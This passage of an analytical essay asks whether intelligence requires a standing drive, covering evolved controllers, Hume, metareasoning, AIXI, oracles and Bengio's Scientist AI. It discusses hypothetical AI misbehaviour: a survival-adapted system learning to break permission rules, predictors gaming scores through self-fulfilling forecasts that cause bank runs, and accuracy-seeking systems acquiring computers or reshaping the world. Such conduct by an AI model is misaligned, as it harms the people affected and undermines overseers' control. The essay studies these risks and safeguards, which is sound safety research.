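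In World 3, Shkolnikov tested whether the populations could adapt. Halfway through the run, he swapped left and right in the food sensor, so that the learned steering took the body away from the food. Populations that he froze at that point then spent less than 1% of their time near the food. Populations that kept mutating recovered to above 40.5% in all three runs, as controllers with the opposite response to the sensor spread. Recovery was reliable only when the size of the mutations could also evolve. With mutations of a fixed size, one version stayed near zero and another reached 44.2%, 53.1% and 4.8%.

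In another test, he moved the food to the other source. The populations that were still adapting spent 80.2%, 54.0% and 71.5% of their time near the food, compared with 43.3%, 17.3% and 19.8% for the frozen ones.

Like a homeostat, a population of these controllers varies blindly, keeps what lasts, and can recover when someone reverses its connections. A homeostat stops switching to new settings once its magnets are stable, but the controllers keep expiring and mutating even when they are doing well.

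Shkolnikov presents the results as evidence that a drive can emerge without a behavioural objective or general reasoning. He concedes that survival acts as a selection criterion for the population, and claims only that no individual controller received an objective. The concession is important because his decision to make food slow the clock had much the same effect as a reward for approaching food. A controller that spends a steady fraction f of its time near food uses up its clock at 1 − 0.95f times the normal rate. With f = 0.034, it lasts about 3% longer than one that never finds food. With f = 0.856, it lasts more than five times as long and has correspondingly more chances to be copied.

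The individual controllers don't seem to want to survive, either. A frozen controller with reversed sensors keeps steering away from what prolongs its life. The population adapts, not the individual controller, so Shkolnikov applies "agency" to the population and the body together. The forum post's claim that self-perpetuation must be every AI's final goal correctly predicts that controllers like these end up spending their time near food, but they do so without representing survival. Whether competition among AI developers selects for survival in a similar way is a separate question.

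The evidence is also narrow. Lineages within a run share a world and a stream of random numbers, so the effective sample size is three. The World 2 runs failed two of Shkolnikov's five checks on whether the starting population could easily evolve better controllers, though they still improved a great deal. He did not test the combined system, in which an id sets priorities for a language model over many tasks, or the safeguards he thinks it would need. He argues that such a system's permissions should stay outside the id's control, because an id that adapts to whatever keeps it going might learn to break a rule that gets in the way. The World 1 results give some support to that worry, at least on a small scale.

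## Whether thinking itself needs a motive

Shkolnikov's controllers have a drive but hardly any thoughts, whereas another argument for the standing-drive view starts with a system that has no body to maintain and nothing to do except understand the world. No finite mind can think about everything, so even a pure observer has to attend to some things and neglect others, drop some ideas, and stop at some point. It will think badly if it does this for no reason, and any reasons it has look a good deal like wants. Unlike the argument from instability, this one doesn't depend on confusing a cause of activity with a preference.

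### Hume on reason and curiosity

David Hume is the usual authority for the idea that thought without desire does not lead to action. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reason only discovers causes and effects, which makes no difference to someone who cares about neither. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debts, so the arithmetic guides a desire he already has. Hume therefore calls reason "the slave of the passions". The passions include calm ones, such as kindness to children, which people mistake for reason because they stir so little emotion.

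The modern version is the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) reviews the main arguments. One is that two people may both believe that giving to famine relief is a duty, yet only one gives. A more sophisticated argument concerns direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so contrary facts count against it, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire, so someone who wants rain isn't mistaken when the sun shines. If that is right, it is hard to see how a belief could also motivate action as a desire does.

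Opponents of the Humean view, such as Thomas Nagel and Thomas Scanlon, think that a moral belief can itself give rise to motivation. People who are asked why they resisted a temptation usually say that it was the right thing to do, without mentioning a desire. Humeans reply that people don't reliably know their own motives. The dispute remains open, partly because philosophers disagree about whether it concerns concepts or psychology.

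If Hume is right, a system with beliefs and no desires would not act. Defenders of the observer view would accept this, since it describes the observer they have in mind. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger theory, that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. If he is right, the observer view gains further support, because a predictor that began with no desires could never reason its way to one, however much it learned. Further training might still give it one.

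Hume's opponents pose a stronger challenge to the observer view because they think some beliefs motivate anyone who has them. If they are right, a system might come to want things simply by learning enough. But Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that a system might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs.

The Humean theory supports the standing-drive view only if thinking is a kind of action. Some thinking is an action, such as working out a tax bill. But nobody decides to notice a dog in the road or to have a tune in their head. Hume later wrote that abstract relations of ideas are "the object of curiosity, not of volition", so his argument about the will doesn't settle what moves a mind to inquire.

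In *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, Hume compares philosophy to hunting. A rich man will spend hours hunting partridges but take no pleasure in shooting crows, because they aren't good to eat. Similarly, people enjoy looking for a truth only if it seems important. Hume thinks most of the pleasure comes from exercising the mind, and that importance matters mainly because it fixes the attention. People come to care about finding the truth as they pursue it, just as hunters come to care about the catch.

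Hume even traces one sort of curiosity, the desire to know the neighbours' business, to an instability. Doubt makes the mind swing from one idea to another, which is unpleasant, so people look for an answer to make it stop. This is close to the standing-drive view, but Hume is describing creatures that dislike doubt. A language model that gives two answers equal probability is also in doubt, in a sense, but the equal probabilities don't make it keep looking for an answer.

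### What a thought is worth

Computer scientists have a more exact account of why a thinker might need values. In work published in 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each step of thinking as an action with a cost and a benefit. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies their idea to language models. The value of a computation c to a system with beliefs b is

VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a | b′)] − max U(a | b) − cost(c)

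Here U(a | b) is the expected worth of action a given beliefs b, and each maximum is over the available actions. The beliefs after the computation are b′, and E averages over the computation's possible results. The system runs the computation with the highest value. When no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

Suppose option A is worth 5, and option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 12. Without further computation, B is the better choice, with an average value of 6. If the system computes B's value before choosing, it gets 12 half the time and chooses A the other half, for an average of 8.5. The computation adds 2.5, so it is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than that. If A were worth 13, the computation would be useless, because the system would choose A whatever the result.

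Most thinking gives less certain results. If a check on B is right 80% of the time, B is worth 9.6 on average after a good result and 2.4 after a bad one. The system now averages 7.3, so the check adds 1.3. A check that is right only 55% of the time adds nothing by itself, since B is still worth 5.4 after a bad result and the system would choose it anyway. But after two bad results, B is worth only 4.8 and the system should switch to A. A system that looked only one step ahead would never run the first check, even if checks used almost no resources.

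The best sequence of computations is usually too hard to work out exactly. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) approximates it by learning a rule for choosing what to compute. The method uses the fact that the value of continuing to gather information lies between the value of one more step and the value of perfect information. For the 80% check, these two bounds are 1.3 and 2.5 before costs.

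All of these results depend on U. If the system is indifferent between the options, no computation can improve its choice, and the value of each computation is minus the resources it uses. Under the rule, the system then stops before computing anything. This is the best argument I know of for the claim that thinking needs a motive, because it shows precisely what is missing without one, which is any benefit from computing.

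### Whether accuracy can take the place of a want

The missing values don't have to be values about the world outside. They could measure how accurate the system's answers are.

Suppose a system has two yes-or-no questions and time to work on only one. It puts the chance of "yes" at 0.5 for the first and 0.9 for the second. If its probabilities are well calibrated, its average penalty under the logarithmic penalty used to train classifiers is about 0.69 on the first question and 0.33 on the second. If an hour's work would settle either question completely, working on the first is better because it removes the larger penalty. This calculation ranks the two lines of thought without ranking any states of the world, so it would be the same whether the first question was about a cancer drug or the number of pebbles on a beach.

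The system also needs a rule for when to stop, so a designer has to set an exchange rate between accuracy and time. If an hour counts as 0.4 units of penalty, the first question is worth the work and the second isn't. This rate is a preference in a thin sense, but it is about answers and computing time, and it gives the system no reason to care whether the drug works.

However, the aim of being accurate doesn't give a system a way to choose which questions to ask. Hume remarked that one can multiply algebra problems to infinity, and that few mathematicians enjoy most of them. There are also infinitely many questions to which a system would assign a probability of 0.5. If the system could pick its own questions and aimed for the lowest average penalty, it would do best with trivial ones, which is the dark room problem again. The questions have to come from something else, such as a user or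 a stream of data. This limits what an observer could do unprompted, though people who want an AI that only answers questions are unlikely to consider that a defect.

### Prediction with and without reward

Two theoretical designs make it possible to see what a motive adds. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. As in Orseau and colleagues' score, a description ℓ bits long, here a program, has weight 2^(−ℓ). If x is the data so far, let

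M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. The probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0)/M(x), with the two values for 0 and 1 scaled to add up to one. If only two programs fitted the data, one of 10 bits that continued with 0 and one of 13 bits that continued with 1, the first would have eight times the weight and the probability of 0 would be 8/9. Solomonoff proved that if any computable process generates the data, even one that involves chance, the total expected squared error of the predictions stays finite however long the data run on.

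This procedure has no reward. Marcus Hutter added one in 2000 to define AIXI, an ideal agent. Its candidate programs take the agent's actions as input and produce observations and rewards. AIXI weights the programs by length as before, and at each step chooses the action that leads to the highest expected total reward up to some horizon. If the reward were always the same, all of AIXI's actions would tie, but it would still have a rule for predicting what each would lead to.

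At this ideal limit, then, understanding the world does not require wanting anything. But Solomonoff's predictor considers every program at once, so it never has to choose what to think about, and no computer could carry out its calculation. It therefore doesn't refute the argument from limited attention, which applies to machines that can exist.

Knowledge-seeking agents are an intermediate case. Laurent Orseau, one of the researchers behind the agents-and-devices score, proposed them in 2011 as agents like AIXI that replace the external reward with a measure of what they learn. His early version was designed for worlds without chance and valued improbable observations. In a world with a fair coin, this agent could keep flipping the coin forever, since each flip has a surprise of 0.69 nats. A 2013 version by Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter instead values an observation by how much it changes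 the agent's beliefs about what kind of world it is in, so flipping a coin the agent already knows to be fair has no value.

Solomonoff's predictor learns from whatever data it receives, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent acts to learn. Its curiosity is a preference about the future, since it chooses whichever future is more informative. So curiosity, in this sense, is enough to make a system an agent, even if the system has no interest in food, money or praise.

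### Whether a goal is the essence of intelligence

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that something without goals isn't intelligent. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he calls having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and says he likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggests that language models do have a goal, predicting the next token. Sutton replies that this is not a substantive goal, because predicting the tokens that arrive doesn't influence them. He also argues that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, so there is nothing for a system's knowledge to be about.

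This question is partly about how to use the word "intelligence". If only systems with goals count as intelligent, the observer view is false by definition, but one can still ask whether a system could understand chemistry better than any chemist and want nothing. McCarthy's definition also describes an ability. A commenter in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* points out that the goals needn't be the system's own, since an intelligent servant is conceivable.

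Sutton's argument about right and wrong is weaker still, because he answers it himself. He says that someone who builds a model of the world makes a prediction, sees what happens and so has a ground truth. He complains that language models predict what a person would say instead of what the world will do. Whether or not that is fair to language models, a system trained to predict the weather would have a standard of correctness without having a goal in his sense.

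Sutton's own design for an agent supports the same conclusion. It has a policy for choosing actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out the current situation, and a model that predicts what will follow from each action. Sutton says the agent learns the model by doing things and seeing what happens, not from reward. An engineer could apparently keep the model and the perception component and leave out the policy and value function. Another commenter similarly proposes dropping Sutton's reward and keeping only the minimisation of prediction error. The commenter argues that such a system would still learn powerful abstractions because it has to compress its data.

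The problem with this proposal is that someone still has to act. A system could learn from records of other people's actions, but observing actions is a poor substitute for trying them. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records may make a good drug look harmful.

Sutton also used to hold a more relaxed view of goals. According to *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on a 2016 essay, Sutton followed Dennett in treating a system as having a goal when that is a useful way to understand its behaviour. On that view, an engineer doesn't have to add a goal separately, and it is harder to argue that a system must have one before it can think.

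In *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas reject the starting point that Sutton and McCarthy share. They object to defining intelligence by how well an agent achieves a goal given in advance, because this takes both the agent and the goal for granted. They describe intelligence as a process of self-organisation through which agents come to exist and make sense of their surroundings, so goals are among its products. On this account a goal doesn't have to come first, but the observer view gains little support, because the process produces agents. The account is also hard to test, because they provide no measure of how much of this kind of intelligence a particular system has.

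### Long tasks and loss of interest

Even if a system can think without wanting anything, it might not accomplish much. Nate Soares argued in 2023 that being good at long tasks and behaving as though one wants things are more or less the same thing. A plan that takes months will meet unforeseen obstacles, and a system that switched to a new target at each one would rarely finish. Soares says a system that keeps returning to the same target has wants in the behaviourist sense, which makes no claim about feelings. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might begin to wonder if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

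Soares adds that the system doesn't have to want the thing it was trained to get. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them, and they invented birth control even though it leads them to have fewer descendants.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a system may be good at identifying which action would produce the most X without wanting X. If asked about Y, it will apply the same skill to that. Soares argued that the real world is too large and chaotic to plan for in advance, so a single answer is not enough. Critics said that one could simply ask the system again whenever something changed.

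I think the critics are right about the system that answers, but asking again doesn't remove the behaviour Soares describes. Someone who asks every morning for the best next step towards X, and then takes it, is pursuing X with the system's help. If a harness asks for each step and carries it out, the harness and model together will keep returning to X, and Soares's definition applies to the pair. One of his critics compared the model to a calculator inside a larger machine, which remains a tool even if the machine has a goal.

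Soares's argument is also about completing tasks, and a system can understand the world without completing any. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but its persistence is limited to moves in the game, so it does nothing to stop an opponent from tipping over the board.

*The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009), an essay by the neuroscientist Ed Boyden for MIT Technology Review, concerns the prediction that intelligent machines will build more intelligent ones, which will build still better ones. Boyden thought this process might soon stop if the machines lacked motivation. A very intelligent machine might work out that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, conclude that inventing a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games instead. It might also see so many possible courses of action that it couldn't choose between them. He called the result a fixed point and argued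 that, to avoid it, designers would need to build in motivation that each generation of machines passes on to the next.

Boyden's worry counts more against the standing-drive view than for it, even though it is sometimes taken as support. The worry makes sense only if great intelligence can exist without much drive. He thinks engineers have to add motivation, and that a brilliant machine could accomplish little without it. But the machine in his example isn't entirely without wants, since it prefers video games to research.

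Boyden's conclusion also doesn't follow for a system in a harness, because the persistence he wanted to build into the machine can come from outside it. An ordinary program can prompt a model for an improved design, test it and repeat for as long as the program is kept running. The loop might still stall because the designs stop improving, but not because the model lacks motivation.

### Letting a procedure direct the thinking

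The main reply to the argument from limited attention is that a fixed procedure can decide what to compute next. Leonid Levin described one of the purest examples in 1973. Suppose the problem is to find a factor of a large number. Factors are hard to find but easy to check. Levin's search works in rounds. In round k, it runs every program of up to k bits, giving a program of ℓ bits 2^(k−ℓ) steps, and checks whatever each program prints. In round 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each of these programs gets twice as many steps in the next round, and the search stops when an answer passes the check.

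The procedure spends more effort on some ideas than others, drops those that take too long, and has a rule for when to stop. A person has chosen the problem and the check, but the search does not depend on the answer's effects in the world. It would run the same way whether the factor was for a textbook or for breaking into a bank. John Clark's dilemma, that one acts either for a reason or at random, leaves out this possibility.

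A defender of the standing-drive view could object that this is a stupid way to think. It favours short programs whatever the problem, and on a hard problem it could run for longer than the age of the universe, whereas a good mathematician notices which ideas are promising. That is true, but a procedure can be flexible without having a stake in the outcome. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) studies programs that choose which sequences of future moves to simulate, based on how much each simulation is likely to improve the final decision. In a game, improving the decision means raising the chance of winning, so those programs have a preference about the board. But the same kind of rule could choose simulations by how much they would improve a forecast.

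There is also reason to think that every thinker must rely on a procedure at some point. Deciding the best moment to stop thinking takes thought, deciding when to stop *that* takes more thought, and so on without end. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this Hamlet's problem and ends the regress by accepting a top-level rule that may not be the best one. Wanting a good answer doesn't solve the problem, because the thinker still has to decide how long to spend deciding. People presumably stop the regress with mental habits they never chose.

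The limited evidence on language models suggests that habit plays a large part in their thinking too. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that reasoning models respond only weakly to point values when they divide a limited number of tokens among several questions. A thinker that followed Russell and Wefald's rule would use more tokens on the questions that were worth more. This doesn't show that the models lack preferences, since they may just be bad at allocating tokens, but it does suggest that they can think productively without closely adjusting their thinking to what is at stake.

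The reply is weaker when computation isn't enough. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which is about agents that operate computer programs through the screen, points out that an agent may have to act on its environment to get an observation, and that a single tool may both return information and carry out an action. When such a system decides what to find out, it is also partly deciding what to do.

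Suppose a system has to say whether an old bridge would hold a 40-tonne lorry, and puts the chance at one half. Studying the drawings would give it an answer that is right 80% of the time, which lowers its average penalty from 0.69 to 0.50. Driving a loaded lorry across would lower the penalty to zero. If the system ranks its options only by how much they improve its accuracy, it rates driving the lorry across more than three times as highly as studying the drawings, even though the bridge may collapse. The ranking at first covered only thoughts, but once it includes experiments it also covers events in the world, and the system has become a knowledge-seeking agent.

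A designer could add a penalty for broken bridges, but that would be an explicit preference about the world. The designer could also restrict the system to computation, but then it would sometimes have to answer "I don't know". Time and equipment raise the same problem as experiments. A faster computer or another month would improve most forecasts, so a system that chose its actions by accuracy alone would have a reason to get them if it could.

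The system could estimate how informative each experiment would be, which is only another forecast, and a person could decide whether to run it. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI depends on a similar separation. This separation works well enough for a bridge, where there is one test to approve and plenty of time to think about it. A laboratory that runs a thousand small experiments a day would need people to approve them at that rate, and its owners would have an incentive to let the system approve them itself.

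## Systems built only to predict

If a predictor estimates what each experiment would reveal and a person chooses which ones to run, the person supplies the preferences and the predictor needs none. Researchers have proposed building advanced AI this way for more than a decade. But for the observer view to work as an engineering plan, someone has to be able to train such a system, and it has to stay harmless once people rely on its answers.

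### Oracles and tools

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined how people might use one safely. They assumed it could be superintelligent and have goals of its own, so many of their precautions confined it, for example by limiting what it could observe or send out.

In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI safety researchers had neglected a simpler design, which he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would find the same route and then drive it. Karnofsky thought that even very advanced software could work as Google Maps does.

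Yudkowsky replied that a route is unusually easy to check, because the driver mostly cares about travel time. A plan for ending a disease would have too many consequences for any user to review. The tool would have to pick out the ones people care about, which is a large part of the difficulty of giving an agent the right goals. Bostrom later added that a powerful search for plans may find one that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. These are good reasons to be careful with a tool's plans, but they don't show that the tool would want anything.

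The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2025 and compared to an oracle. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the mathematical case for its central component in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe the older work on oracles as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists, whereas they want to train a predictor that is very unlikely to develop preferences.

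### From what people said to what is true

A language model trained to continue text learns what people would write. If someone asks it whether a drug works, its answer reflects what a person might say, including mistakes and sales talk. Bengio and colleagues would therefore rewrite the training data first. They would enter direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and almost everything else as a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a true record that the society's FAQ stated this in 2025.

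The predictor then has to explain the records. For each record that someone claimed X, a component called the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible causes, along with others such as the author's motives. The predictor assigns probabilities to these unobserved statements, and training adjusts them according to how well they account for the data.

Suppose a drug has an even chance of working. A research team that tests it will report success with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.1 if it doesn't. Three teams test it independently and all report success. The probability of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 if the drug works and 0.1³ = 0.001 if it doesn't, so the chance that it works rises from 50% to 99.8%. If the second and third teams had only repeated the first team's claim, their reports would add no evidence, and the chance would be 89%. The predictor needs the source and date of each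 claim to tell these cases apart.

The same numbers show why a search for explanations tends to favour facts. A team reports success 45% of the time, averaged over both possibilities. A model that treats the three reports as unrelated gives them a joint probability of 0.45³, or about 0.09. A model in which a single fact underlies all three gives them (0.512 + 0.001)/2, or about 0.26.

However, the hidden cause that best explains what people say may not be the truth. If one manufacturer paid all three teams, its wish for a good result might explain their reports just as well. The predictor could also come to use "X is true" to mean that experts believe X, since both meanings would fit most records. Bengio and colleagues reply that the phrase also has to fit with measurements, paraphrases and contradictions across the whole dataset, so a wrong meaning would usually conflict with some of the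 data. They treat this as an assumption that needs testing. It is most plausible in a field like chemistry, where measurements are plentiful, and less plausible for a question such as what a politician intended, which nobody can measure directly.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a system to report what it has worked out rather than what a person would say. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* offers a partial solution, in which the system may withhold information but won't lie.

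### Consequence invariance

The ideal answer to a question is a Bayesian posterior probability,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, D_n is a fixed dataset of n records, and P_0 is a prior that favours short explanations, much as Solomonoff's predictor does. The training objective reaches zero only when all the predictor's answers equal these probabilities. Nobody can compute them exactly, so a neural network approximates them. For a hard question, the Explainer can propose several sets of intermediate statements, and the system averages the predictor's answers over them.

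Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the model, and never on the effects of those answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong. To produce an honest predictor, they require that training never reward, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers. This rule also covers choosing among saved versions of the network, so a developer who kept whichever version proved most accurate after release would break it. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of publishing an answer.

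They also give a formal definition. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every such σ. In other words, the predictor can't favour one future over another when nothing in the evidence or the prior distinguishes them. An untrained network will almost certainly fail this test, so Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its reshuffled version alike.

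In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line, one step at a time, and the predictor's forecasts influence where it goes. If the forecast chance of a right step is between 25% and 75%, the marker steps right with that probability. A predictor could therefore steer the marker to +5 by forecasting that a right step is more likely whenever the marker is below 5, and a left step whenever it is above, and every forecast would be accurate. This requires favoring right at both −3 and +3. But swapping left and right is one of the allowed reshufflings, so an invariant predictor that favors right at +3 must favor left just as strongly at −3. It therefore can't steer the marker toward +5 from both positions.

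It can still steer the marker to 0, though, because leaning left at +3 and right at −3 is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A more common difficulty is that few outcomes people care about have a mirror image. A bank failure and a quiet day at the bank differ in many ways that show up in the evidence, so the formal definition does little to restrict how a predictor treats them. The protection must then come mainly from the rule about training.

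### The safety theorem and its conditions

The predictor also acts as a guardrail for its own answers. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. It measures this increase in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the harm. Raising the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, for example, raises the log-odds by about 2.3. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

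Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, its answers would together raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a limit that the designers choose. Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The definitions of C and R group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

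Before training, the dangerous share of each group is at most R. Training multiplies that share by at most C, so the average over all groups afterwards can't exceed C × R. The theorem is therefore reassuring only if there is good reason to think both C and R are small.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The argument for a small C is that no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident.

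The chatbot calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. But a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly treated flattery as harmless might misjudge all 10,000 replies for that reason. Bengio and colleagues accept in an appendix that dangerous predictors could be far more common if harmful mistakes lie in directions where the training objective barely changes.

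The formal condition on C is also weak, since C only has to be finite. If R were one in a billion and training produced a dangerous predictor every time, C could be a billion, and the theorem would guarantee only that the probability is at most 1. In practice, researchers can't compute either number directly. They could show that a claimed value of R is too low by finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores, but a failed search wouldn't show that the value is right. The groups that matter most are also hard to sample, because a network with random parameters almost never predicts well.

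The theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior P_n rather than by what would actually happen, so a predictor that helps cause a disaster doesn't count as dangerous if nothing in the data pointed to the disaster. Even the ideal predictor's guardrail might be inadequate, because it checks each answer separately. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the system releases 50 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by 0.09. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 4.5, which multiplies the odds by about 90. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone who deploys the system would have to check or assume that this doesn't happen.

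Their paper reports no implementation or experiments. It states what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for doing it. It also leaves open whether the finished predictor would match ordinary language models given the same computing power. The 2025 plan starts more modestly, by fine-tuning an existing model to estimate risks and using it as a guardrail for other AI systems.

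Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that critics object that the approach would be less technically solid in practice and that it might arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. BGR's *LawZero Will Be An 'Honest' AI That Protects You From Rogue Agents* points out that LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, also has to persuade AI companies to use it. The technical objection matters most for the observer view, and only a working system could answer it.

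### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a predictor with no goals can affect the world when people act on its answers. Suppose a well-known system forecasts the chance of a run on a certain bank, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. A forecast of 30% would be accurate, because the chance of a run would then be 30%. A forecast of 95% would also be accurate, because frightened customers would queue up and raise the chance to 95%.

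Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a bank run counts as 1 and no run as 0. If each forecast, once published, makes the chance of a run match the number it gives, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475 for the 95% forecast. If training rewards the system for accuracy after publication, it will therefore favour the forecast that causes the run, even if nobody has given the system any interest in banks.

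More generally, let q be the announced probability and f(q) the actual probability of a run after the announcement. The expected penalty is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q))

The first term measures how far the announced probability is from the true one. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is smallest when a run is almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. A system can lower its penalty by reducing either term, so a false forecast can even earn a better reward than an accurate one. If announcing 100% made the chance of a run 97%, the penalty would be 0.03² + 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.03, compared with 0.0475 for the accurate forecast of 95%.

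Some announcements have the opposite problem, which is that no forecast is accurate once the system publishes it. Suppose the government rescues the bank only if the forecast chance of a run is above 50%. The actual chance is 10% with a rescue and 60% without one. The closest forecast the system can publish is then 50%, which is off by ten percentage points.

### Remedies and their limits

In 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle. A random device occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone can read it, and the oracle is scored only when this happens. Since nobody reads the scored answers, they can't affect the outcome, and the oracle's best strategy is to forecast what would happen if its answer went unread. If the chance of a bank run would then be 20%, the oracle will forecast 20%.

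That may not be what the bank's managers need to know, since the chance could change once people read the forecast. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle also gets only one score per hundred questions on average, and someone has to wait for the outcome each time. Erasing one copy's answer also doesn't stop people from reading a second copy's forecast for the same bank. If they do, the first copy's best forecast depends on the second's, and self-fulfilling forecasts become possible again.

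Bengio and colleagues suggest asking Scientist AI about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no influence. This is more convenient because nothing has to be erased, but it creates a problem if the hypothetical contradicts what the system has already learned. The probability of an answer y given a hypothetical x is the probability of both divided by the probability of x. If x is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so training doesn't constrain the answer.

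The consequence-invariant training described in the 2026 paper removes the reward for influencing events. The predictor learns from records whose outcomes have already happened, so no forecast can score better by changing what happens next. This training doesn't determine which of the two accurate forecasts to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the surrounding software, which must follow explicit rules that people can inspect. For example, it could choose the consistent forecast with the lower probability of harm, here 30%. The guardrail could also help by limiting how much a forecast raises the log-odds of a run compared with silence. A forecast of 30% raises them by about 0.5 and one of 95% by about 4.3, so a threshold of 1 would allow the first and block the second.

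A rule that favours fewer bank runs encodes a preference about the world. The design moves that preference out of the network and into a few lines of code that people can read, argue about and change. This is an advantage, but the rule covers only harms that somebody has specified and that the predictor recognises.

Competition could bring the incentive back even if every developer follows the rules. Two companies might train forecasters on fixed records, but when two forecasts would both be accurate, one company's software happens to publish the higher and the other's publishes the lower. After many banks like this one, the first company will have an average penalty of about 0.0475 and the second about 0.21. Customers who buy the more accurate product will choose the one that causes bank runs, so the market will have selected it for its effects even though no training process did. The same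 thing could happen inside a company if managers fund research teams based on last year's accuracy.

### Whether an oracle has a drive for accuracy

Some critics of oracles argue that a predictor does have a goal, accuracy, and that this goal can be as dangerous as any other. An AI that pursued accuracy above everything might try to acquire more computers or make the world simpler and more predictable. Bengio and colleagues accept that making the world more predictable might be useful to an AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions.

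The formula for the expected penalty shows when this argument works. If the answer can't affect the outcome, f(q) is the same whatever the system says, so the second term is constant and the system can lower the penalty only by bringing its forecast closer to the truth. If the answer can affect the outcome, and the system receives its score afterwards, making the outcome more predictable also lowers the penalty. The system can then improve its accuracy by changing the world, which is what a drive for accuracy would have to mean here.

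The scoring period also matters. Training that scores each published answer separately favours self-fulfilling forecasts, such as the 95% forecast. If the score is a total over many years, training also favours answers that make later questions easier, for instance by encouraging people to form regular habits. A system with other ways to act would have more options, such as acquiring computers, if its score could reward that.

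For a predictor trained only on fixed records, accuracy is only the training objective, and changing the world can't improve its score on records that already exist. Its training therefore gives it no reason to seek predictability. The network could still acquire a goal by accident, which the intervention test might reveal.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

If a harness repeatedly queries an honest predictor for the next step towards a goal and carries out the answers, the harness pursues that goal even if the predictor has no drive. For example, a short program could generate a thousand possible plans for doubling a company's profits, use the predictor to estimate each plan's probability of success, and carry out the plan with the highest estimate.

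The program's search also makes the predictor's mistakes matter more. Suppose a thousand plans each have a 30% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates are right on average but typically off by about five percentage points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will be around 46%. The program will choose that plan because the predictor overrated it, even though it is no better than the rest.

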